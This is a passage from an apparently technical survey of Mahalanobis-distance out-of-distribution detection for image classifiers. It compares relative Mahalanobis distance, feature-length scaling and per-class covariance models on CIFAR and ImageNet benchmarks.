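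Real near-OOD images are also harder to detect because they resemble particular classes, so they lie closer to some centres than to others. The effect of adding a class therefore depends on which class it is. A Galápagos fur seal might be easy to detect with a network trained only on vehicles and furniture. Adding a hundred more kinds of furniture would make little difference, but adding the sea lion could bring the nearest centre much closer. A larger set of training classes is more likely to include a class this similar to the OOD image.

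Results on ImageNet are consistent with this. *MahaVar* reports AUROC averaged over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. On near-OOD images, MD scored 71.2%, against 74.8% for MSP. On far-OOD images, MD was slightly ahead, at 86.2% against 84.7%. All three networks had a thousand classes, however, so the comparison can't show that the number of classes caused MD's weakness on near-OOD images.

Huang and Li varied the number of ImageNet classes but did not measure MD, and no published experiment seems to do both. If crowding were the main cause of MD's failure, adding centres to a fixed network should lower the scores of OOD images and leave most ID images' scores unchanged. If detection were already poor with ten centres, the problem would lie in the features.

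## Feature directions that do not separate the classes

MD adds up an image's deviations in all d feature directions, including those where every class has the same centre. If an OOD image differs from the known classes in only a few directions, random variation in the others can hide the difference. The relative Mahalanobis score, RMD, corrects for this without changing the class centres. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, MD's near-OOD AUROC falls by 25.5 points, while RMD's falls by 9.7.

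### One useful feature among 1,024

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with simulated data. The data have 1,024 features and two classes, each with 10,000 training points. The classes are centred at −1 and 1 in the first feature and at 0 in all the others. Every feature has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. The OOD points form two clusters, centred at −3 and 3 in the first feature, and otherwise have the same distribution as the known classes.

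In the first feature, a typical OOD point is 2 away from the nearest class centre, which is eight standard deviations. This adds 64 to its squared distance, and a detector that used only this feature would make almost no mistakes. But the other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45. The average squared distance is therefore 1,024 for ID points and 1,088 for OOD points, and the two groups overlap. These figures imply an AUROC of about 83.4%, close to the 83.13% that Ren and colleagues measured.

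The same calculation shows how the result depends on the number of features when only the first is useful:

| Features | Extra distance of OOD points | Spread of ID scores | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 14 | 99.4% |
| 512 | 64 | 32 | 90.9% |
| 1,024 | 64 | 45 | 83.4% |
| 2,048 | 64 | 64 | 75.7% |

This failure needs only two classes, and it happens even though 10,000 points per class give very accurate centres.

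### Subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian

RMD fits one more Gaussian, this time to all the training images together, ignoring their labels. If μ̂_0 is the average of all the training features and Σ̂_0 is their covariance around it, then

RMD(x) = MD(x) − (x − μ̂_0)ᵀ Σ̂_0⁻¹ (x − μ̂_0)

The subtracted term is the same for every class, so it does not change which centre is nearest. Up to an additive constant, RMD is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the single Gaussian's density to that of the best-fitting class.

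Whitened features show which directions cancel. With them, the covariance of all the images is the identity plus the covariance of the class centres. Choose axes along which the centres are uncorrelated, and let b_i be their variance along axis i. That axis contributes

(x_i − μ_{c,i})² − (x_i − μ_{0,i})²/(1 + b_i)

to RMD, where c is the nearest class. If all the centres coincide along the axis, b_i is zero, the two terms are equal and the contribution vanishes. If the centres are widely spread, the second term is small and the deviation counts almost in full.

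In the simulation, the useful feature has b_i = 16. An OOD point's squared distance in that feature averages 65 from the nearest class and 8.5 from the single Gaussian, so its RMD, the difference between the two, averages about 56.5. For ID points both distances average 1, so their RMD averages zero. In the other 1,023 features, the two distances cancel almost exactly. The spread of ID scores therefore falls from 45 to about 1.4, and Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 100%.

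Linderman and colleagues give another interpretation of RMD using a Dirichlet process mixture model, which always leaves some probability that a new point belongs to an unseen class. In this model, the centres of known and unseen classes come from the same Gaussian distribution. When classes are compact compared with the whole dataset and have many images each, RMD closely approximates the log-odds that an image belongs to a new class. With a shared covariance, the full model's AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were within 0.01 points of RMD's.

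Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) suits near-OOD detection, where the unknown images show new classes similar to the known ones. But an image of a texture or a house number fits neither the known classes nor the model's distribution for new classes well, so RMD discards some of the evidence that the image is unusual.

### The same centres with much better results

Zhang and colleagues tested RMD on the same networks as MD. The table gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC.

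| ID dataset | MD, near / far | RMD, near / far | Gain, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.20% / 89.72% | 89.80% / 92.20% | 5.6 / 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.69% / 69.39% | 80.15% / 82.92% | 21.5 / 13.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.93% / 74.72% | 82.57% / 88.06% | 20.6 / 13.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 55.44% / 74.25% | 76.99% / 86.38% | 21.6 / 12.1 |

RMD uses the same estimated centres, shared covariance and minimum over classes as MD. If the centres were too inaccurate to be useful, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on them could hardly add more than 20 points. The gain is therefore strong evidence that badly estimated centres are not the main cause of MD's failure on these networks. It is weaker evidence about the covariance, because errors in Σ̂ along the shared directions also appear in Σ̂_0 and partly cancel.

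Crowding affects RMD too. RMD drops 9.7 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, close to the 10-point loss from crowding in the model of equally spaced centres and to MSP's 7.8-point loss. The match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that most of the rest of MD's decline comes from variation that RMD's subtraction removes.

For these networks, RMD still trails ASH on ImageNet-1K, by 1.2 points on near-OOD images and 9.4 points on far-OOD images. ASH prunes and rescales the network's features before computing an energy score.

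### How many directions the centres use

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the effect of the number of classes. C centres can differ in at most C − 1 directions, just as two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane. With 512 features, ten classes leave at least 503 directions in which all the centres coincide, while a hundred classes can leave as few as 413. If these shared directions were the cause, MD should do worse with ten classes than with a hundred, but on the benchmarks it does worse with a hundred.

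A rough calculation shows how large the discrepancy is. It assumes that features are Gaussian, that an OOD image's extra distance lies entirely in the C − 1 directions where class centres can differ, and that RMD removes all the variation in the other directions and nothing else. MD's near-OOD AUROC then determines the size of the extra distance, which predicts RMD's AUROC.

| ID dataset | Directions where centres can differ | Remaining directions | RMD, predicted | RMD, measured |
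|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 503 | over 99% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 413 | 68% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | 199 | 313 | 68% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | 999 | 1,049 | 58% | 77.0% |

RMD should make detection almost perfect with ten classes and barely help with a thousand. In fact it helps least with ten.

One possible reason is that the class centres differ substantially in far fewer than C − 1 directions. RMD nearly cancels the directions in which they differ only slightly, so those directions add little noise. The calculation would match the measured results with about 25 useful directions for CIFAR-100, 40 for ImageNet-200 and 60 for ImageNet-1K.

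Ren and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. OOD images deviated clearly more than ID images only in the 120 directions with the largest variance within classes. Mahalanobis distance (MD) reached its highest AUROC, 79.72%, with just the top 76 directions, compared with 74.98% with all directions and 81.08% for relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). They chose 76 by looking at the test results, whereas RMD has nothing to tune.

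For ImageNet, Linderman and colleagues found that classification accuracy with a ViT stopped improving after about 256 of its 768 principal components. In *WDiscOOD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) ranked the whitened feature directions of a ResNet-50 by how well they separate the thousand classes, and varied the number they treated as class-separating from 10 to 2,000. Detection improved as this number grew and levelled off only when it was large. The class centres therefore probably differ along fewer than 999 directions, but 60 seems too few.

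The other possibility is that real features vary more than Gaussian ones. If some ID images deviate strongly in every direction at once, both of RMD's distances rise, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the excess. RMD's benchmark results are consistent with both this explanation and ordinary noise in many shared directions.

Random variation that is equal for ID and OOD images can pull AUROC down towards 50% but not below it, so a result below 50% suggests another cause. Huang and Li report an AUROC of 46.33% for MD on iNaturalist. For that to happen, many OOD images must lie closer to the class centres than ID images do, so the OOD images must vary less in some directions.

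### A score with no class centres

On CIFAR-10, RMD did worse than the calculation predicted, probably because the shared directions contain useful information as well as noise. Kamoi and Kobayashi had already found useful information in these directions while studying their marginal Mahalanobis score, the single-Gaussian distance that RMD subtracts.

One experiment used CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and SVHN as the OOD set, and split the ResNet's 512 principal components into the first 9 and the remaining 503. A classifier using the first 9 reached 94.1% accuracy, as good as with all 512, while one using the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But the 503 components were more useful for detection. MD had an AUROC of 94.05% with them and 88.09% with the first 9, compared with 93.92% using all 512.

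They then gave the marginal score the same additions as the full 2018 method and compared the two on 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD test set. When both detectors were tuned on images from the OOD test set, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.8 points. Many of these scores were above 99%, which left little room for a difference.

Results varied more when the detectors were tuned on one OOD dataset and tested on another. With a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the marginal score reached 85.1% on Tiny ImageNet and 76.7% on LSUN, against 58.4% and 43.4% for the version with class centres. With a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the class centres helped by 3.6 and 5.4 points.

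Nearly all these tests used OOD images from quite different datasets. On near-OOD images, the marginal score did much worse. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 52.88% for the marginal score and 74.91% for MD. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 83.81% and 88.49%.

Class centres add little when an image is unusual in ways unrelated to its class, but they are essential when it shows an unfamiliar object in a familiar style. This explains why subtracting the marginal score works so well on CIFAR-100. The marginal score alone hardly distinguishes CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, so RMD loses almost no useful information by removing it.

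The shared directions also contain useful information at ImageNet scale. Chen and colleagues removed the most class-separating directions (1,000 of 2,048 for a ResNet-50 and 500 of 768 for a ViT) and measured the distance to the overall mean in those that remained. The table gives AUROC averaged over six OOD test sets.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.84% | 88.89% |
| MD | 86.64% | 94.27% |
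| Leftover directions only | 86.56% | 93.72% |
| Weighted sum of both parts | 87.23% | 94.44% |

The leftover directions did better than the class-separating ones on Textures and OpenImage-O, and worse on iNaturalist and the two scene datasets. However, MD already worked well on both networks, and the leftover directions may be less informative in networks where MD fails.

### Large gains with few classes, small gains with many

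RMD also outperforms MD when there are few classes, which suggests that the damage from shared directions doesn't come from having many. Ren and colleagues tested a classifier of DNA sequences from ten kinds of bacteria, with sequences from 60 other kinds as the OOD set. MD's AUROC was only 53.10%, compared with 68.98% for RMD and 66.53% for MSP. MD had reached 66.19% earlier in training but got worse as the network became more accurate, although the number of classes never changed.

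They also compared pretrained networks before and after further training on the ID classes. The features for the DNA sequences and the CLINC150 chatbot requests came from BERT, a language model.

| ID dataset | Classes | Network | MD / RMD before | MD / RMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA | 10 | BERT | 48.46% / 60.36% | 55.87% / 72.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ViT | 67.19% / 79.91% | 94.42% / 93.09% |
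| CLINC150 | 150 | BERT | 75.48% / 91.98% | 97.92% / 97.62% |

After this training, MD slightly outperformed RMD with 100 and 150 classes but still failed with ten. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on the ID classes made most of the features useful.

Even with a thousand classes, RMD does not always outperform MD by much. With the ViT that Linderman and colleagues used, RMD's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 80.03%, compared with 78.97% for MD, and the two methods had practically the same far-OOD AUROC. With the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used, RMD's near-OOD AUROC was 21.6 points higher than MD's on the same test sets.

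The ViT has fewer features than classes, so its class centres could differ in every direction. But if two thirds of the principal components hardly help classification, RMD had plenty of variation to remove. RMD's small gain suggests that this variation did little harm, or that removing it also removed useful information.

### Results from 2026

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested RMD on features scaled to length one. They compared it with ten earlier detectors and their own Vendi Novelty Score (VNS), which measures how much an image would add to the diversity of each class's features. These are the AUROCs on ImageNet-1K, averaged over the two near-OOD and three far-OOD test sets:

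| Network | MSP | RMD, scaled features | VNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.03% | 88.07% | 87.48% |
| Swin-T | 82.48% | 87.16% | 88.79% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.55% | 85.27% | 89.27% |
| Average | 81.69% | 86.83% | 88.51% |

RMD ranked first of the twelve detectors on the ViT, second on the Swin and sixth on the ResNet-50, where the best detector, AdaSCALE, reached 92.12%. Only VNS had a better average over the three networks. A score built from a thousand class centres can therefore still compete with the newest detectors.

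The study didn't include RMD on the original features, but its MSP results for the ResNet-50 match those of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal place, so the two studies almost certainly used the same network. If so, scaling the features raised RMD's AUROC by only 0.6 points on near-OOD images and 4.0 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it changed the near-OOD results by less than 0.3 points. RMD's subtraction may already correct for much of the variation in feature length, at least for near-OOD images.

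Scaling can also make the subtraction unnecessary. Müller and Hein found that, with scaled features, RMD did slightly worse than MD on average across 44 newer ImageNet models.

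## Unequal spread and feature length across classes

MD uses the same covariance to measure the distance to every class, but in many ImageNet networks some classes spread much further than others. Much of the difference seems to come from the length of the feature vectors. Scaling every vector to length one lowered MD's average FPR95 in 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested. Scaling helped about as much with ten classes as with a thousand, so this problem depends more on the network than on the number of classes.

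### A wide class and a narrow one

Suppose a network has 512 features and two Gaussian classes of equal size. The narrow class has a variance of 0.5 in every direction and the wide class has a variance of 1.5, so the shared variance is 1. Squared distances then average 256 for images of the narrow class and 768 for the wide one. Both averages would be 512 if each class had its own covariance.

A threshold of about 830 accepts 95% of all ID images. The rejected 5% all belong to the wide class, so a tenth of that class's images are rejected. An OOD image near the narrow class might have a squared distance of 1,024 under that class's own covariance, which is 16 standard deviations above the class average. The shared covariance halves this distance to 512, well below the threshold, so the detector accepts the image.

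This happens with only two classes and no estimation error, so more training images wouldn't help.

### How much real classes differ

Linderman and colleagues tested whether one covariance could fit all thousand ImageNet classes. They took the first 128 principal components of a ViT's features, estimated a covariance matrix for each class, and measured how much each pair of matrices differed. They then simulated a thousand matrices that differed only through sampling error. The real matrices were systematically further apart than the simulated ones. The simulation assumed Gaussian features, so heavy tails could explain part of the gap.

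A class with above-average variance in one direction usually had above-average variance in nearly all the others. Classes therefore tended to be wide or narrow overall, like the two in the example.

Müller and Hein measured the mismatch with a single number for each network. If Σ̂_c is the covariance of class c alone, let

A_c = Σ̂^(−1/2) (Σ̂_c − Σ̂) Σ̂^(−1/2)

For a direction u of length one in the whitened features, uᵀA_c u is the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance. It is 0.5 if the class has one and a half times the shared variance. The variance deviation is the average of its square over all directions,

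E_u[(uᵀA_c u)²] = [2 tr(A_c²) + (tr A_c)²] / [d(d + 2)]

averaged again over the classes, where tr is the trace.

The two-class example has a deviation of 0.25, because each class's variance differs from the shared variance by half in every direction. SwinV2-B is about as uneven, at 0.26. A ViT-B trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, has a deviation of only 0.05. If the features were Gaussian, sampling error would contribute 2/N_c, or only about 0.0015 for a class of 1,300 images.

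### Feature length

If a class is Gaussian with centre μ and covariance Σ, the squared length of its feature vectors averages ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ). The squared length is a sum over many directions, so high and low values mostly cancel. For example, with 1,024 features of variance 1 and a centre 32 away from the origin, the squared length averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78. The length is therefore about 45, and 95% of images fall within 4% of that.

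Feature lengths can vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance. To allow for this, Müller and Hein simulated features using the class centres and shared covariance they had estimated for SwinV2-B. The simulated lengths stayed close to each class's average. The real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails.

The features of SwinV2-B and of a ViT trained with the DeiT3 recipe also had heavy tails along individual directions. The augreg ViT came close to the Gaussian prediction on both checks.

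Differences in feature length could explain why some classes are wide overall and others narrow. If one class's feature vectors are twice as long as another's and vary in direction by the same amount, that class will spread twice as far in every direction. But the ViT that Linderman and colleagues examined was a different network, so this link is only a plausible guess.

### Why short features look familiar

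Suppose an image's whitened features are μ + e, where μ is the nearest centre and e is a deviation perpendicular to it. Multiplying the features by s changes the squared distance to that centre to

(1 − s)²‖μ‖² + s²‖e‖²

With 1,024 features, a threshold of 1,100 would be typical for Gaussian classes. The table shows what happens to an OOD image if ‖μ‖² is 900 and ‖e‖² is 1,300.

| Length, relative to the original | Squared distance | Result |
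|---|---|---|
| Double | 6,100 | Flagged |
| Unchanged | 1,300 | Flagged |
| Half | 550 | Accepted |
| Zero | 900 | Accepted |

Halving the length of the feature vector moves the image away from the centre along μ, but it also shrinks the deviation in all the other directions, which affects the distance more here. Even a vector of zeros is accepted as ID, because it has none of the random variation that alone gives an ordinary ID image a squared distance of about 1,024.

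Müller and Hein found the same pattern when they rescaled the SwinV2-B features of NINCO images and left those of the ID images unchanged. MD detected every OOD image at double length, but accepted all of them at every length from about half the original down to zero.

Even without any rescaling, images with long features also got high scores and images with short features got low ones, whether they were ID or OOD. ID images with long features therefore raise the threshold, and OOD images with short features fall below it undetected.

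OOD images can have long or short features. In several networks, NINCO images tended to have longer features than ImageNet images, but synthetic images, such as a plain black square, often produce weak activations and therefore short features. These short features help explain why MD can miss images that look easy to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled 17 kinds of synthetic noise as simple tests, and MD with SwinV2-B failed ten of them, where failing means an FPR95 of at least 10%.

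### Scaling every feature vector to length one

Mahalanobis++ (MD++), which Müller and Hein proposed, removes length before computing any distances:

1. Divide each training image's feature vector by its length.
2. Compute the class centres and the shared covariance from the scaled vectors.
3. Divide a new image's feature vector by its length, then compute MD with the new centres and covariance.

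Suppose a network has two features and two classes. The first class has training images at (4, 1), (4, −1), (20, 5) and (20, −5), so its centre is (12, 0). The second has the same points with the two features swapped, so its centre is (0, 12). In the shared covariance, each feature has a variance of 38.5 and the two features are uncorrelated. An OOD image has the feature vector (6, 6), whose direction is midway between those of the two class centres.

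| Image | Features | MD | Scaled features | MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, short | (4, 1) | 1.7 | (0.97, 0.24) | 2.0 |
| ID, long | (20, 5) | 2.3 | (0.97, 0.24) | 2.0 |
| OOD | (6, 6) | 1.9 | (0.71, 0.71) | 19.4 |

When most of the shared variance comes from differences in feature length, a difference in direction adds little to the Mahalanobis distance. The distance then can't flag an out-of-distribution image that differs in direction without also flagging in-distribution images with long feature vectors. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length leaves only the small differences in direction within each class, so the out-of-distribution image stands out.

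Across the 44 ImageNet networks, scaling reduced the mean FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over five OOD test sets. On NINCO alone, it fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. The table gives the variance deviation and the average FPR95 over the five test sets for six networks of similar size. MIIL and augreg2 are two more training recipes, and EVA02-B is another transformer.

| Network | Deviation, original / scaled | FPR95, MD | FPR95, MD++ |
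|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 / 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3 ViT-B | 0.24 / 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 / 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| augreg2 ViT-B | 0.14 / 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| MIIL ViT-B | 0.12 / 0.09 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| augreg ViT-B | 0.05 / 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Scaling made class variances more alike in every network here except the augreg ViT. But the deviation is a poor predictor of how well MD works. EVA02-B has a much larger deviation than the MIIL network but a much lower FPR95. Across the eleven networks for which Müller and Hein give the deviation, its correlation with MD's FPR95 is only about 0.1. The MIIL network improved by 16.7 points although its deviation barely changed, so scaling must also help in other ways, probably by stopping OOD images with short features from getting low scores.

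With SwinV2-B, the ID images that MD wrongly rejected came from 634 of the thousand classes, and MD++'s scaling raised this to 728. Müller and Hein take the increase as a sign that the shared covariance fits more classes. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so even a detector that rejected 5% of them at random would affect only about 920 classes. MD++ is closer to that figure than MD, but it still rejects images from some classes disproportionately often.

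MD++ also passed all 17 noise tests with SwinV2-B. The improvement was smaller in some networks without ImageNet-21K pretraining. A ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K failed 16 tests before scaling and 15 after, so short features can't be the only reason MD misses synthetic images.

### What scaling discards

MD++ can't detect an image whose feature vector is unusual only in length. In the two-feature example, an image with features (400, 100) gets the same MD++ of 2.0 as one with features (4, 1), because the two vectors point in the same direction.

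Feature length can contain useful information. Longer features usually mean larger logits and more confident predictions. Some earlier detectors relied on OOD images having shorter features, although NINCO shows that this isn't always true.

Scaling raised the average FPR95 in three of the 44 networks. Two of these were augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, one base-size and one large, where it rose by 2.6 and 2.9 points. Their feature lengths already varied little and had no visible correlation with Mahalanobis distance, so scaling had little to correct.

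The third was a ResNet-50, whose average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its near-OOD FPR95 improved from 75.5% to 65.4%, but the averages imply that its far-OOD FPR95 rose from about 32% to 43%. In this network, feature length seems to have helped MD recognise far-OOD images but made near-OOD images harder to recognise.

Partial scaling is a possible compromise. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divide each feature vector by a power of its length and find that the best power depends on the network and the dataset.

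### Letting each class have its own spread

Another approach is to estimate a covariance matrix for each class but pull it towards the shared one. This limits the sampling error that makes fully separate estimates unreliable. Linderman and colleagues do this with hierarchical Bayesian models, which treat the class covariances as random draws from a common distribution.

In a single direction, the estimated variance of class c is roughly

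(ν₀σ₀² + N_cσ̂_c²) / (ν₀ + N_c)

where σ₀² is the shared variance, σ̂_c² is the variance of the class's own images, and ν₀ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose a class has 1,300 images and a variance of 2, and the shared variance is 1. The estimate is 1.91 if ν₀ is 130, 1.5 if it is 1,300 and 1.09 if it is 13,000. The method chooses ν₀ by fitting the training features, so it needs no OOD images. The more the classes really differ, the weaker the pull.

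They tried three versions:

- The full model estimates a complete covariance matrix for each class, with one ν₀ for the whole matrix.
- The diagonal model estimates only a variance along each axis, with a separate ν₀ for each. It first rotates the features so that the shared covariance has no correlations.
- The coupled diagonal model adds a scale factor for each class that raises or lowers all its variances together, because classes tend to be wide or narrow as a whole.

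The table gives their ImageNet-1K results with a ViT-B, including those for a version of the model with one shared covariance. Accuracy is the share of ID images classified correctly.

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 78.97% | 92.57% | 80.41% |
| RMD | 80.03% | 92.59% | 80.41% |
| Shared covariance | 79.28% | 92.70% | 80.41% |
| Full | 70.66% | 86.31% | 76.78% |
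| Diagonal | 80.60% | 90.85% | 76.54% |
| Coupled diagonal | 80.98% | 90.72% | 76.52% |

The diagonal models did slightly better than a shared covariance on near-OOD images, but they lost about two points on far-OOD images and nearly four points of accuracy. Even the near-OOD gain is doubtful, because the coupled model beat RMD by 1.7 points on SSB-hard, which is contaminated, but by only 0.2 on NINCO.

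Wide classes may be responsible for the far-OOD loss. In a model with 768 features, doubling a class's variance halves every squared distance to its centre but adds a fixed penalty of 768 × log 2, or about 532. An image at a squared distance of 2,000 from the centre of an ordinary class would score 2,000, while an image equally far from the centre of a class with twice the variance would score 1,000 + 532 = 1,532. A distant OOD image can therefore look more familiar because one class is wide.

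Partial pooling worked better in simulations with two features and ten classes of 20 training points each. When the class covariances differed greatly, the hierarchical models clearly beat RMD, and the full model did best. Separate covariances without pooling worked well only with enough points per class. But the data were simulated from the full model, which gave it an advantage.

On real images, the benefits were less predictable. With CIFAR-10, the full model had a small advantage over a shared covariance on near-OOD images and a 1.1-point advantage on far-OOD images. With CIFAR-100, all three versions did worse than a shared covariance on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. MD already worked well with the ImageNet ViT, so these results don't show whether partial pooling could make MD work on a network where it fails.

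### The number of classes or the network

Müller and Hein suggest that MD's problems are less severe on smaller datasets, because scaling seemed to help less on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. Their own averages don't support this:

| ID dataset | Classes | Networks | FPR95, MD | FPR95, MD++ | Reduction, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | 33.8% | 24.5% | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8 | 52.5% | 44.1% | 8.4 |
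| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.6 |

The networks differ between datasets, so the small downward trend means little. But scaling shows no sign of helping more as the number of classes grows. With a ResNet-18, scaling raised AUROC by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, so the gap between the two datasets grew slightly, from 8.4 points to 10.0. For these networks at least, feature length doesn't explain why MD does worse with a hundred classes than with ten.

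MD can also fail badly with only ten classes. Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. The training compares only the directions of the features, so their lengths can vary freely. MD's AUROC was 59.0%, and scaling raised it to 96.8%.

MD's results can vary widely even between networks with the same architecture and training dataset. Two studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Müller and Hein, tested ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 against the same six OOD datasets. MD's average AUROC was 65.8% in the first study and 78.5% in the second, while MSP's was 78.6% and 79.7%. When Linderman and colleagues ran their own version of MD on the benchmark's ResNet-18s, their results nearly matched those of Zhang and colleagues, so the difference probably comes from how the networks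 were trained.

The ImageNet networks all have a thousand classes, yet MD's average FPR95 ranges from 19.7% to 95.5% across them. The augreg and augreg2 ViTs started from the same pretrained network and differ only in their final training on ImageNet-1K, but MD's FPR95 is 28.5 points higher for augreg2. Scaling cuts that gap to 9.9 points.

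## How training and feature dimension shape the class centres

With 1,000 classes, Mahalanobis distance can be among the best detectors or no better than chance, depending on the network. Training seems to matter more than the number of features, even though a network with fewer than 999 features can't place 1,000 class centres all the same distance apart.

### Four networks with the same thousand classes

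The table gives FPR95 averaged over the same five OOD test sets. The first row comes from *MahaVar* and the others from Müller and Hein.

| Network | Accuracy | MSP | MD | MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, benchmark version | 76.2% | 68.1% | 83.9% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-50, more accurate version | 80.9% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 54.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
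| ViT-L, augreg | 85.8% | 40.2% | 21.0% | 23.9% |

The benchmark version is almost certainly the network that Zhang and colleagues used, because its MSP results match theirs to within a tenth of a point. The more accurate version has the same architecture and the same 2,048 features, but MD's FPR95 is 34 points lower with it, while MSP's is 4 points higher. The two studies may differ in details, but such a large change in MD's FPR95 alone suggests that training altered the features in a way that specifically affects MD.

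With the contrastive network, MD's FPR95 is about what a detector would get by accepting images at random. The features still contained useful information, since a detector that used the nearest training images reached an FPR95 of 47.0% when every feature vector was scaled to length one. RMD's subtraction hardly helped, giving 90.2%, but the same scaling brought MD down to 44.5%. Scaling also greatly improved MD on the contrastive network trained on CIFAR-10.

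Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also helps. Müller and Hein tested ten networks with and without it, and MD's FPR95 was lower with pretraining in all ten pairs, by about 15 points on average. MSP's FPR95 fell by about 13 points in the same pairs, so most of the benefit isn't specific to class centres. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K can undo much of this benefit. MD does much worse on the augreg2 ViT-B than on the augreg one, although the two differ only in the learning rate and data augmentation used at that stage and the augreg2 model is slightly more accurate, at 85.1% against 84.5%.

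### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It appears when a network keeps training after it already classifies every training image correctly. As *MahaVar* summarises it, four things happen together:

1. The features of each class shrink towards the class centre.
2. The centres move to equal distances from the overall mean and from one another.
3. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's centre.
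4. The classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest centre.

Real networks rarely collapse completely, but many show the same tendencies.

Tight classes with widely spaced centres don't automatically improve detection with MD, because MD measures distance relative to the spread within classes. If the shared covariance shrinks by the same factor in every direction, every squared distance grows by that factor and the ranking stays the same. Detection improves only if new ID images gather around their centres more than OOD images do. Collapse on the training images doesn't guarantee that new ID images will gather there, or that OOD images won't.

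MD also does not need a network that has collapsed onto the known classes. Janiak and colleagues tested DINOv2, whose training used no class labels and so did not directly train it to group images by ImageNet class. On this network, MD's average FPR95 was 33.8%, the fourth lowest of 21 networks.

Other networks did need training on the known classes. For a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, further training on ImageNet-1K lowered MD's FPR95 from 53.2% to 35.7%, and for a base-size EVA02 it lowered it from 56.5% to 40.8%. RMD's FPR95 changed much less, falling from 39.8% to 37.6% for the ViT and rising from 36.7% to 40.3% for EVA02. Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern earlier with a ViT on CIFAR-100. Further training seems mainly to remove variation that RMD already corrects for.

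### Why equal spacing needs C − 1 dimensions

The centres of C classes can differ in at most C − 1 directions, and equal spacing requires all C − 1. Three equally spaced centres form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. In general, equally spaced centres form a simplex, which gains one dimension with each added class.

To prove this for any number of classes, let v_c be the vector from the overall mean to the centre of class c. In the simplex, all these vectors have the same length R, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees. With a thousand it is 90.06 degrees, so the vectors are almost perpendicular.

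Now take any weights a_1, …, a_C and add up the weighted vectors. Multiplying out the squared length of the sum gives

‖a_1v_1 + … + a_Cv_C‖² = R² · C/(C − 1) · [(a_1 − ā)² + … + (a_C − ā)²]

where ā is the average weight. The right-hand side is zero only if all the weights are equal. So if we leave out one of the vectors, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero, no combination of the others cancels out unless all their weights are zero too. The remaining C − 1 vectors are therefore linearly independent, and they need at least C − 1 dimensions.

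A thousand class centres can all be the same distance from one another only if the feature space has at least 999 dimensions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 and a Swin-B has 1,024, so both have enough. A ViT-B has 768, which is enough for only 769 centres.

### How much a shortage of dimensions costs

A network with too few dimensions can still come close to equal spacing. Suppose all the v_c have length one, and put the cosines between them in a C × C matrix. In d dimensions, this matrix has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to C. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared cosines, and it is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, at C²/d. Leaving out the C entries that compare a centre with itself, the average squared cosine between different centres is at least

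(C/d − 1)/(C − 1)

For 1,000 classes and 768 features, the minimum mean squared cosine between class centres is 0.0003, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.017. Some arrangements reach this minimum, and the squared distances between their centres vary by only about 1.7%.

The augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K come in four sizes, and three of them have too few features for the class centres to form a simplex. The table compares the smallest possible variation in squared distance between centres with the average FPR95 that Müller and Hein measured.

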